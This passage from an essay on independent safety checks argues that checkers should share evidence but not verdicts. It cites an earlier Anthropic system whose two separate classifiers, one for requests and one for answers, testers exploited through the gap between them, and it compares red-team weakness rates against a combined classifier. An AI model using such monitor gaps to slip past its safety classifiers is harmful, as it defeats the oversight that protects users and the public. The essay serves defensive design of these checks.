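Operators can resolve part of the conflict by letting checkers share evidence but not verdicts, since blinding only requires hiding the verdicts. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier that saw only the user's request and another that saw only the model's answer, and testers exploited the gap. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the answer together with the request. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older one. That is about half the rate, but if the systems were equally good, a difference at least this large in the new one's favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. The new classifier also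 cost more to run. Still, two checkers could plausibly both miss a danger that is visible only when their evidence is combined.

Software makes it easy for checkers to share evidence and still reach their verdicts independently. A nurse spends several minutes working out a dose before seeing her colleague's answer, but a platform's filter can record its own score in a fraction of a second before receiving the developer's score. A DNA supplier could likewise screen an order before opening any warning about the buyer.

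Operators could also treat warnings and clearances differently. A warning from another company can prompt a closer look, as the whistleblower's warning did at Danske Bank. A clearance can tempt the next company to look less closely, so an operator should not lower its own standard because another company has approved a customer. As with banks, one company's false alarm could make every provider wary of an innocent customer, such as a virologist with a legitimate project, unless the warning included the facts behind it and the customer could correct them.
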